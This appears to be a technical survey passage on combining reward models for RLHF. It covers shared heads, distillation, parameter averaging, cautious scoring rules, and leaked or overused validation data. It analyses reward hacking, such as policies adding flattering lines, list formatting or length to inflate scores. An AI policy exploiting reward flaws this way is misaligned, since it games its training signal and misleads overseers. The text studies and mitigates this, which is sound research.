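Most of a reward model's parameters belong to the language model underneath, so a developer who trains the components can let them share it. Each component then has its own output layer, or *head*. It can also have its own *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra parameters that adjusts the base model. Let $P$ be the number of parameters in the base, $h$ in a head and $a$ in an adapter. Zhang and colleagues give these totals, to which the last column adds the number of passes through the network:

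| | Parameters to store | Passes per response |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | $M(P + h)$ | $M$ |
| Shared base, separate adapters and heads | $P + M(h + a)$ | $M$ |
| Shared base, separate heads | $P + Mh$ | 1 |

Adapters save memory but little computation, because each one changes the activations inside the network and so needs its own pass. Separate heads on a shared base save both. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models built on Gemma-2B take up about 90 GB of disk, while one base with ten heads takes up 9.34 GB. The ten heads have 20,480 parameters in total.

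A weighted sum of linear heads is even cheaper than the table suggests. If $f$ is the vector of features that the base computes and $v_j$ holds the parameters of head $j$, then

$$\sum_j w_j \,(v_j \cdot f) = \Big(\sum_j w_j v_j\Big) \cdot f$$

The developer can add up the heads once and keep the result as a single head, so one well-trained head on the same features could do anything the blend can. Blending may reduce the noise from training each head, but any error from the shared features remains.

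Ahmed and colleagues take the lowest score among three heads on a shared base, which does not reduce to a single head. In reinforcement learning, their shared model did about as well as three separate reward models, as judged by a larger reward model. Training it took one pass over the preference data, compared with nine for the separate models (three each). However, the models had only 1.3 billion parameters, and Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among heads on a shared base was only weakly related to errors.

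Adapters allow more variety among components than separate heads. When Zhang and colleagues used three components for best-of-K sampling, adapters did about as well as separate models, and both did better than separate heads. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with adapters scored 4.35 on a benchmark of two-turn conversations, compared with 4.20 for the one trained with separate heads, a difference within the margin of error. Adapters did not work on a base that had never learned to predict rewards, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the whole base on part of the preference data.

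Another method builds several components into one network by switching off a different fixed set of units for each. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses this method to train four overlapping components for simulated robot tasks, with less computation than training four separate networks. Its networks have six layers of 256 units, so the savings may not carry over to language models.

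None of these methods helps a developer who wants to combine finished reward models from different organisations, because those models have different bases.

### Distilling the blend into one model

*Distillation* works even when the models have different bases. The developer scores a large set of responses with the blend and trains one new model to reproduce the scores. This requires no new human labels, and only the new model has to run afterwards.

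Distillation saves computation only if the developer later scores enough responses. For a blend of four equal-sized components, scoring each response used for distillation takes four evaluations, and training the new model on it once takes about as much computation as three more. Distilling on 100,000 responses therefore takes as much computation as 700,000 evaluations. Each later response saves three evaluations, so the developer breaks even after about 233,000 later responses. A single training run as large as Ahmed and colleagues' would just about reach that number.

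No published work seems to have tested distillation for a fitted blend of reward models, but related work is encouraging. *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) describes two 7B reward models trained to predict the ratings of much larger models, so that the larger models do not have to run during reinforcement learning. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) proves that a single text generator can learn from an ensemble's majority vote, using only unlabelled prompts, and keep the ensemble's guaranteed rate of improvement with more data. The theorem does not cover models that score text.

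The distilled model will copy the blend most accurately on responses like those used for distillation. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from such responses, so the distilled model's scores could differ more from the blend's where accuracy matters most. The developer also loses the separate scores and cannot change the weights or add a component without distilling again.

### Averaging the parameters

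*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) combines reward models by averaging their parameters. The name stands for "weight averaged reward models", where "weight" means a parameter of the network. The developer fine-tunes several reward models from one pre-trained language model, using different learning rates, data orders and other settings. All of them have to be trained, but the developer runs only the averaged network.

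Averaging works because a network's output changes almost linearly over small distances. Let $r(\phi)$ be the score that a network with parameters $\phi$ gives to some response, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average of $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_M$. If the networks are close together, then

$$r(\phi_j) \approx r(\bar\phi) + \nabla r(\bar\phi) \cdot (\phi_j - \bar\phi)$$

Averaging this over all $M$ networks cancels the last terms, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The averaged network's score is therefore close to the average of the $M$ scores. The same holds for unequal weights that sum to one. The approximation fails for networks that differ in architecture or pre-training, because parameters at the same position in two such networks can have unrelated functions.

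In tests on pairs of reward models for summaries, averaging the networks' parameters and averaging their scores gave almost equal accuracy. When Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, the network with averaged parameters reproduced fewer of the wrong labels and did better on summaries from other language models. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a fraction $p$ of training runs learn to use a feature, averaging the scores gives it an influence proportional to $p$, while averaging the parameters gives it an influence proportional to $p^2$. With averaged parameters, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore has about 20 times the influence of one that 20% learn, compared with 4.5 times with averaged scores. Features that help a network memorise wrong labels tend to vary from run to run, so averaging the parameters reduces their influence.

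In the best-known result, summaries from a language model trained for 3,500 steps with the parameter average of six reward models had a 79.4% win rate against summaries from one trained for 3,000 steps with the best individual reward model. A larger language model judged the summaries, and the same kind of model had supplied the preference labels for training the reward models. This is good evidence that parameter averaging can beat selection without extra computation at run time, at least as measured by that judge. It does not show that averaging parameters beats averaging scores. Ramé and colleagues compared the two only with two reward models, where averaging parameters did better, because larger ensembles took too much computation.

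Going from six reward models to ten did not improve the best result. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the added models were less accurate, which would be a reason to fit the weights. But fitting is slow here, as it was for merged safety classifiers, because the pairs must be scored again for each set of weights. With 1,000 pairs, testing the 888,030 combinations for eight components would take nearly 1.8 billion evaluations.

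*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2025) avoids this search by fitting the merging weights with gradient descent. It copies certain layers of a language model eight times, trains the copies together on preference data, and merges them into one reward model. One copy always gets a weight of 0.75, and a fit on 1,000 preference pairs divides the remaining 0.25 among the other seven. The fit starts from equal weights and takes at most 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. If it uses the Adam optimiser, as other parts of the training do, the seven weights can hardly move more than about 2% from where they start, so the method is nearly the same as merging those seven copies equally.

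With a 1.1-billion-parameter base, the best version of the merged model ranked 57.6% of pairs correctly on a helpfulness test, compared with 55.0% for the average score of four separate reward models, a difference of 13 pairs out of 500. An ordinary reward model with the same base ranked only 44.6% correctly, which is worse than guessing, so it is hard to tell how the method would perform with stronger models. In reinforcement learning, two of the three versions generally did better than a WARM average of three reward models when scored by a 13B reward model trained on the same preference data.

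## What happens when a model is trained against the combined score

Validation data show how accurate a combined score is on ordinary outputs. But best-of-K sampling and reinforcement learning select for high-scoring outputs, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the components overrate it. With more optimization, the selected outputs become less like the ones the developer used to fit the weights.

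Suppose that the quality of responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and that the combined score adds an independent normal error with variance $V$. The highest of $K$ scores is on average $m_K\sqrt{1+V}$, where $m_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. A share $1/(1+V)$ of that is real quality and the rest is error. For $K = 16$, $m_K$ is 1.77:

| | Error variance | Quality of the chosen response | Overstatement of its quality |
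|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of five, ρ = 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Average of five, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| Perfect score | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |

The validation score of a selected component is too high for the same reason. The overstatement does little harm in this example, because quality keeps rising with $K$. Real optimisation goes wrong when very large errors are easier to find than very large improvements in quality.

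### How a policy exploits one component

In reinforcement learning, developers usually limit how far the *policy* (the language model in training) can move from its starting point $\pi_0$. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[S(x,y)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the *KL divergence* measures how different the new policy's outputs are from the old one's, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this is

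$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{S(x,y)/\lambda}$$

Now suppose one response in 10,000 has some feature, such as a flattering last line, that adds 5 to component $j$'s score and nothing to quality. The feature adds $5w_j$ to the combined score. If it has no connection with the rest of the score, training multiplies its odds by $e^{5w_j/\lambda}$. The table gives the share of outputs that have the feature after training:

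| Weight on the flawed component | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 69% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A validation set of 1,000 pairs (2,000 responses) would most likely contain no example of the feature, so neither selection nor fitting could account for it. Selecting one model is then a gamble, because the flawed component gets a weight of either 1 or 0. Blending dilutes the flaw but adds the flaws of every other component with a positive weight. If the penalty is halved along with the flawed component's weight, the benefit of the lower weight is lost.

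The policy gains most from the component with the largest product of weight and possible score increase. A component with a weight of 0.05 whose score can rise by 40 is more dangerous than one with a weight of 0.5 whose score can rise by 3. Capping each component's score helps, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues do this with the log-sigmoid transformation they use to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. Negative weights are especially risky in training because they reward the policy for outputs that score badly on that component, and a response can be bad in many ways.

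### A bound for best-of-K sampling

Afrin and Shihab prove a bound that does not require normal distributions. Let $z_k$ be the blend's error on the $k$-th response to a prompt, and suppose that for every number $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t z_k}\right] \le e^{t^2 v/2}$$

This condition means that the errors average zero and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. It also makes $v$ an upper bound on the error variance. For any positive $t$,

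$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_k z_k\right] \le \frac{1}{t}\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t z_k}\right] \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log K / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. The chosen response's error cannot exceed the largest error among the $K$ responses, so the score overstates that response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v \log K}$ in expectation, apart from any offset shared by all responses to the prompt. On average, the chosen response's quality falls short of the best of the $K$ by no more than twice this amount.

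For $K = 16$ and components with normal errors of variance 1, the bound is 2.36 for one component, 1.94 for an average of five at $\rho = 0.6$, and 1.05 for an average of five independent ones. These bounds are two to three times the overstatements in the first table. In 120 simulated settings with normal errors, Afrin and Shihab found that the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound.

The bound grows slowly with $K$, rising by only 41% when $K$ goes from 16 responses to 256. With five components at $\rho = 0.6$, a developer could sample 59 responses per prompt and have the same bound as with 16 responses and one component. With five independent components, the developer could sample about a million. The bound applies to any fixed weights that sum to one, so weights that reduce the error variance also tighten the bound, provided the tails stay light.

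The condition on the tails can require $v$ to be much larger than the error variance. The flattering last line adds 5 to one score in 10,000, so it contributes only 0.0025 to the component's error variance. But to satisfy the condition for that error alone, $v$ has to be about 1.36, more than 500 times as large. A developer who estimates the variance from validation data and uses it as $v$ could therefore get a bound that is far too low.

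The errors must also average zero on the responses the search considers. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that choose each new response based on earlier scores, but only if the errors keep the same average and tails whatever has been seen so far. Their result does not cover a policy trained against the score, because training can shift the outputs toward ones the components score too highly.

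### Best-of-K with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab's main test compares three ways of using a pool of five reward models: selecting one, weighting them equally and fitting the weights. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school maths problems, and each method picked the answer it scored highest from the same 32. The fitted weights were non-negative and minimised the blend's estimated error variance on 120 of the problems. Another 120 were used for testing.

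On 44 of the test problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. Choosing by the selected reward model's score gave a correct answer on 9 of these problems, compared with 12 for the plain average and 13 for the fitted weights. Taking the lowest of the five scores also gave 13, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement. These differences are too small to rank the methods.

The differences in overstatement are clearer. The selected model overstated its chosen answers by 0.10 more than the plain average did (95% interval 0.07 to 0.14). The fitted weights overstated theirs by 0.02 less than the average, a difference within the margin of error. Combining the scores therefore clearly reduced overstatement, but fitting the weights added little or nothing. Only 3% of the generator's answers were correct, so the results may not carry over to stronger generators.

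In an earlier test, Afrin and Shihab measured quality with a separate reward model instead of correct answers. Using four components instead of one reduced the overstatement by 33% for one generator and 46% for another, but reduced the shortfall in quality by only 10% and 16%. They tested only one set of four, so part of the change may come from the particular models added.

They also tried to use 80 pairs of answers to calculate a guaranteed limit on the overstatement. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the limit was no tighter than the full range of the scores. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. A validation set large enough to fit weights is therefore much too small to guarantee how those weights will perform under search.

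### Worst-case and variance-penalised scores

Coste and colleagues tested two alternatives to the plain average in 2023. *Worst-case* scoring uses the lowest score in the pool. A *variance-penalised* score subtracts a charge for disagreement from the average:

$$S_{\text{pen}} = \bar s - \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} (s_j - \bar s)^2$$

Suppose five components score one response at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9, and all score another at 4. The first response scores higher under the plain average (4.2 to 4). The second scores higher under the worst-case rule (4 to 3) and the penalised score with $\gamma = 0.5$ (4 to 1.3). Neither of these cautious rules detects an error that all the components share, because it raises every score together.

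Both rules need the components' scores to share a zero point. Adding a constant to one component's scores for a prompt does not change which response has the highest average, but it can change which has the highest minimum or the smallest variance across components. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this during reward model training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the pair's average toward zero. If the reward models are already trained, a developer could instead subtract from each component's scores its average over several responses to the same prompt.

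Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the standard for true quality, to avoid paying for human labels. They had it label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then used the labels to train five smaller reward models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy by best-of-K with up to 12,500 responses, or by 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

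In best-of-K with clean labels, all three ways of combining the scores avoided *overoptimisation*, in which further search lowers true quality. With noisy labels, the plain average overoptimised, but the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

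Coste and colleagues report gains of up to about 75% over single reward models with noisy labels, but a percentage of a reward score means little when the zero point is arbitrary. Win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter standard preferred the result to that of a single reward model, with noisy labels and $\gamma = 0.5$:

| | Reward models with 7 million parameters | Reward models with 1.3 billion parameters |
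|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K, plain average | 57.7% | 72.3% |
| Best-of-K, variance penalty | 61.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, plain average | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, variance penalty | 59.0% | 63.1% |

The penalty adds 1.5 to 3.6 points in best-of-K and 7 to 8 in reinforcement learning, which can move the policy much further. The reward models also disagreed more as the policy trained against their plain average, with the variance of the five scores rising to 2.5 to 3 times its starting level. With noisy labels and a small penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%. Weights fitted before training therefore have to work on outputs where the components disagree far more than they did on the validation data, and where a wrong weight does more harm.

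Coste and colleagues compare the combined score with the average of the five single models, so the comparison does not show how a selected model would have done. But they found that validation loss did not predict which reward models would overoptimise. In one set of five, the model with the highest loss did not overoptimise, although others with lower losses did. Selecting the model with the lowest validation loss would not have avoided overoptimisation.

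The sample outputs include a factual error that none of the rules prevented. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model wrote a long paragraph repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the cautious rules gave more sensible answers but put the airport 43 and 70 miles away, when the real distance is about 14. This is only one example, but the reward models were small and trained on the same labels, so they probably all lacked the information needed to detect the error.

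### Components with different pretraining

The five reward models in Coste and colleagues' pool all started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether different starting points help. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks, which gave 25 reward models for each combination of size and task.

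On validation data, the 25 models were nearly interchangeable. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on outputs that one of them had been used to select. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, its score for that summary was 2.21 points above its score for a random one. The gain was 89% as large when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. Two models from different runs chose the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two from the same run.

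An average of five models from different pretraining runs therefore did better than an average of five from the same run. The table gives the win rates of the best of 64 summaries against ordinary ones, judged by a larger reward model:

| Parameters per reward model | Single model (average) | Five from one pretraining run | Five from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
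| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

In a rough comparison, these results also show that an ensemble can be competitive with a single model of similar total size, but is not reliably better. On the first task, five 770-million-parameter models from different runs, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model (85.0% and 85.3%). Five 220-million-parameter models did much worse than one with 770 million. On the second task, replies from a helpful assistant, five 770-million-parameter models from different runs slightly beat one 3-billion-parameter model, 79.2% to 77.9%.

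Unlike Coste and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average usually matched or beat more cautious rules. The exceptions were mainly the smallest models on the summary task. Eisenstein's group used preference labels from people and mostly larger reward models, so errors specific to individual reward models may have been less of a problem.

In reinforcement learning, different pretraining runs made a large difference when the KL penalty was weak. The next table gives the larger reward model's score for helpful replies after training against 220-million-parameter reward models:

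| KL penalty λ | Single model (average) | Five from one run | Five from different runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the three options perform almost equally. Relaxing the penalty further worsens results with the single models and improves them with the most diverse pool, until the policy starts to overoptimise against that pool too. Much of a diverse pool's advantage therefore comes from allowing the developer to train with a weaker penalty.

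Even the most diverse pool had errors that all five members shared. In training for helpfulness, the share of replies written as lists rose to about half, both when the model was trained against the pool's average score and when it was trained against three of the five members individually. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy on news articles, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

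Fitted weights would probably not have prevented the lists, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The labels therefore gave no reason to reduce the weight on components that favoured lists. The choice of evaluator can also hide such problems. A prompted language model that was not trained on the preference data found more reward hacking than the larger reward model, which was trained on it.

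### Changing the weights during training

If the outputs move away from the validation data, a developer can choose or weight the components again during training. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) picks one of four reward models for each batch of prompts. It uses a *bandit algorithm*, which balances trying uncertain options against using the best one known. The algorithm predicts from the prompts how useful each model will be and adds a bonus for models it has rarely tried on similar prompts. The chosen model ranks the policy's responses, the policy trains on the rankings, and the algorithm treats a low training loss as a sign of a good choice.

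Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a single model selected by its RewardBench score, with a plain average, and with weights updated after every batch by the *multiplicative weights* algorithm, which shrinks the weights of components with higher losses. The table gives the trained policy's average accuracy on three tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
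| Before training against reward models | 71.8 | 56.2 |
| Plain average | 73.7 | 57.2 |
| Weights updated after every batch | 74.1 | 58.0 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 74.7 | 58.3 |
| Selected reward model | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| LASeR | 76.3 | 60.7 |

When used for training, the selected model beat both weighted sums with both policies, although it was not the best of the four reward models for Llama, where another reached 75.1. LASeR's lead over the selected model seems real, since its results varied by less than 0.3 points on each test over five runs. Training with LASeR also took half as long as training with the plain average, because only one reward model had to score each batch.

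The weighted sums may have done badly because the reward models differed in scale and quality, rather than because of blending itself. Each model's score was the log probability it assigned to the response, which can vary in scale from model to model, and Nguyen and colleagues did not normalise it. A method that kept the pairs on which the four models agreed most, and so did not depend on scale, reached 75.4 with Llama and 59.1 with Mistral, about the same as selection. Differences in quality also hurt a plain average. Training Llama against the weakest reward model alone left it at 71.6, slightly below its starting score.

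LASeR's advantage probably comes more from matching reward models to prompts than from adapting to the policy's changing outputs. When Nguyen and colleagues reused a selector trained on different prompts and kept it fixed during the new training run, accuracy was 76.2, almost the same as when the selector was updated. LASeR treats low training loss as a sign that a reward model is good, which is questionable because a reward model that always prefers longer answers would be easy to learn from. However, when they instead used the correctness of the preferred and rejected answers as the signal, accuracy fell to 73.9, and they do not explain why.

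This experiment does not test the most direct form of refitting, in which people label the policy's latest outputs and the developer fits the weights to those labels. That would need few labels compared with training a reward model. With four components and 300 newly labeled pairs, estimating the weights adds only about 0.005 to the log loss compared with rescaling one component.

If 69% of the policy's outputs end with a flattering line, about 43% of random pairs have one output with the line and one without. Labels on these pairs would quickly reveal the component that rewards the line, and the fit would lower that component's weight. But if every output has the line, pairs of current outputs contain no information about it. The developer should therefore include pairs that compare a current output with one from the starting policy.

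A developer can also look for such flaws before training by searching against each component separately. Suppose the developer samples 1,000 responses to each of 300 prompts and, for each prompt, labels the one that the component scores highest by comparing it with an ordinary response. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 responses and adds 5 to the component's score, about 17 of the 300 labelled responses would have it under the normal model in the first table. Finding as many examples among random responses would take about 170,000 labels. The search takes 300,000 evaluations per component, so it is most practical for small reward models. It also needs labels from people, or from a judge that does not share the components' errors.

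## What happens when validation data are leaked, overused or manipulated

Validation data can mislead a developer in three ways. A component may have been trained on the same examples, so its validation score partly reflects memorization. Developers may have tried so many sets of components and combination rules on the same examples that the best result is largely due to luck. Or someone may have designed a component, or chosen the labels, to increase that component's weight in the combination.

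### A component that has memorised part of the validation set

Suppose three components each vote for one of the two responses in a pair, and their errors are independent. Two of them are honest and right 85% of the time. The third is right on 78% of new pairs, but it trained on 40% of the validation pairs and gets all of those right. Its validation accuracy is

$$0.40 \times 1 + 0.60 \times 0.78 = 0.868$$

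Selection therefore picks the third component. On new pairs the developer gets 78%, seven points less than either honest component would have given.

For independent votes, the best weight on a component with accuracy $p$ is its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and logistic regression approaches the same value as the number of pairs grows. The measured accuracies give weights of 1.73, 1.73 and 1.88. The third weight is the largest, but the honest pair has 3.47 between them and wins whenever they agree. The blend is then just a majority vote, which is right with probability

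$$0.85^2 + 2(0.85)(0.15)(0.78) = 0.92$$

| Share of validation set memorised | Measured accuracy of third component | Its fitted weight | New pairs right, selection | New pairs right, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.0% | 1.27 | 85% | 92% |
| 40% | 86.8% | 1.88 | 78% | 92% |
| 80% | 95.6% | 3.08 | 78% | 92% |
| 90% | 97.8% | 3.79 | 78% | 78% |

Selection picks the wrong component once the third component has memorised 32% of the validation set. The fitted blend doesn't fail until 86%, when the third component's weight exceeds the other two combined and the blend's output always matches that component's. Equal weights give 92% in every row.

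Blending votes protects against a leaked component only if the others can outvote it. In a pool of two, the component with the larger weight decides every disagreement, so blending is no safer than selecting one model. Correlated errors also weaken the protection. If the two unleaked components always voted the same way, the fit would give them a combined weight of only 1.73, and the leaked component would outvote them after memorising 40% of the validation data.

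Blends of scores fail more gradually than blends of votes. For example, two components that have memorised no validation data might have independent errors of variance 1, while a third has error variance 2 on new pairs and no error on memorised ones. If the third has memorised 60% of the validation set, its measured variance is 0.8, so selection picks it and the error variance on new pairs is 2. The fitted blend has an error variance of 0.49, compared with 0.40 for the correct weights and 0.44 for equal weights. If the third has memorised 90%, the blend's error variance rises to 1.06, which is worse than using either of the first two components alone.

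### Leaks in public preference data

The best-documented leak involves RewardBench, which many developers use to choose among reward models. In 2024 the RewardBench team told Skywork, a company that trains reward models, that about 5,000 prompts in its public training data might overlap with the benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, then counted matches of more than seven consecutive words in three public datasets and in a cleaned version of their own:

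| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching prompts in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 445 |

The first Skywork dataset overlapped with 23% of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts. Nobody seems to have copied them deliberately. Llama 3.1 405B had written the part of the dataset that contained them, and the RewardBench team suspected that it was reproducing prompts from its training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) report direct evidence of the same problem in other models. Across 20 benchmarks, some base models (models before any fine-tuning) reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A reward model built on such a base model could have been exposed to the validation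 data even if its own developer never used them.

Unlike the leak in the invented example, the Skywork leak did not raise scores. When Liu and colleagues retrained on the cleaned data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 93.8 to 94.3. They suggest that the preferences in the removed pairs differed from RewardBench's. The training data shared prompts with the benchmark, but another reward model had chosen the preferred responses, so a model that memorised those pairs would not necessarily learn the benchmark's answers. The changes are also small enough to be noise. Matching prompts are therefore a reason to investigate a component, but their number is a poor measure of how much its score is inflated.

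Liu and colleagues' later experiments look more like overuse. They filtered their data further and added new samples, which produced models that scored 96.8 and 95.5 on RewardBench. They did not release those models, partly because they could not tell whether the scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. This could be because of overfitting or because the benchmark measures the wrong things.

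*RewardBench 2* uses new prompts from people, whereas most earlier benchmarks took theirs from existing evaluations. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, but the new task is also harder, so the whole drop can't be attributed to leakage. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of the 1,865 cases in *RewardBench 2* require a model to pick the best of four responses. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the best response above all three others only 73% of the time if its errors were independent, so the format alone could account for most of the drop. *Beyond Rubrics* also shows how a developer can divide the benchmark, using 500 cases for development and another 1,263 for testing. But the new prompts are public too, and they will enter training data in the same ways as the old ones did.

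### How fast selection and blending use up a validation set

Validation data can mislead a developer even if no component was trained on them. In *adaptive overfitting*, a developer uses the result of one experiment to design the next and tests both on the same examples. The developer's choices then gradually fit chance features of those examples.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how large the effect can be. Adapted to this setting, it starts with $k$ components that guess at random. The developer measures each one on 1,000 validation pairs, reverses those that scored below 50%, and combines all $k$ in an equally weighted vote. Every component and every vote is still right on only 50% of new pairs.

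| Random components | Validation accuracy of the best one | Validation accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

The best component's excess grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ and the vote's as $\sqrt{k/n}$. The vote's excess grows faster because the vote depends on a fact about every component from the validation data, so small chance errors add up, while selection uses only which component scored best.

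*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 10,000 random variables and random labels. The researchers kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in the training set and in a holdout set of 10,000 examples, and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. An equally weighted vote of 500 such variables appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout set, but its true accuracy was 50%. Avoiding fitted weights therefore doesn't protect against an inflated score if the developer chooses which models to combine using the same data used to test them.

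Real pools are smaller, and a simple count shows what they use up. For $N$ rules fixed in advance, the chance that any rule's validation accuracy is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2N e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 1,000 pairs and a 5% chance of failure, $\varepsilon$ is 5.4 points for selection from eight components. Searching the 888,030 combinations of their weights in steps of 0.05 raises it to 9.3 points. Since $8^6$ is about 262,000 and $8^7$ about 2.1 million, one such search weakens the guarantee as much as six or seven rounds of selection, each from a new pool of eight that the developer assembled after seeing the last winner. Blending therefore weakens the guarantee faster, but a developer who selects from dozens of pools can weaken it more than a single fit would.

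This count is a worst case, because similar weights give almost the same rankings. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) credits Arora and Zhang with a less pessimistic measure, which is how much information it takes to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but nothing learned from the test set. For example, "equal weights on the three newest models" is a shorter description than a list of eight weights with four decimals each.

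Experience with ordinary model development is more reassuring than the theory. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 training configurations and compared the one that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test set. On CIFAR-10, an image benchmark, the two had the same test accuracy in 48% of runs, nearly always because they were the same configuration. The main comparisons covered 24 pairings of a model type with a benchmark. In 20 of them, the average advantage from tuning on the test set was smaller than ordinary run-to-run variation. Rankings of models hardly changed as long as every model had the same advantage.

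Comparing a blend with its components is unfair if the developer tunes the blend's weights on the test set but leaves the components as they are. Fregonara and colleagues also studied selection from 30 candidates (100 in one check), where theory predicts little harm, so their result does not show that fitting many weights on test data is harmless.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a way to ask many questions of the same hidden data. The developer fits weights on an open set of labelled examples, and a program called Thresholdout guards a second, hidden set. Each question asks for the average of some quantity, such as the accuracy of a blend:

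1. Thresholdout computes the blend's accuracy on both sets.
2. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, such as four points plus some random noise, it returns the figure from the open set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden set's figure with random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In the second step the developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden examples. The third step reveals more, so the budget limits how often it can happen, and the noise hides the influence of any single example. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and its reported accuracy was off by at most about four points, the size of the threshold. When Dwork and colleagues correlated 20 of the variables with the label, the method still found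 a good classifier.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than most developers of reward models have. To answer 100 questions to within five points, with 95% probability and the smallest possible budget, the theorem requires about 5.5 million hidden examples. Collecting a fresh set of about 1,700 examples for each question would give the same guarantee with 166,000 in total. The theorem requires less data than fresh sets only when the number of questions is enormous, because its requirement grows with the logarithm of that number. Dwork and colleagues got good results in experiments with much looser settings than the proof needs, but a developer who copies those settings is relying on the experiments rather than the theorem.

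### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method answers a narrower question. They designed it for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions again and again and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The leaderboard only has to be right about the best submission so far, and the Ladder takes advantage of this:

1. It stores the best accuracy it has released.
2. For each new blend, it computes the accuracy on the hidden set.
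3. If the new figure beats the stored one by more than a fixed step, it releases the new figure, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise it repeats the old figure.

With a step of one percentage point, the released figure can rise at most 100 times, however many blends the developer submits. A blend that gains two pairs out of 1,000 by chance doesn't raise the figure, so the developer can't accumulate small chance gains.

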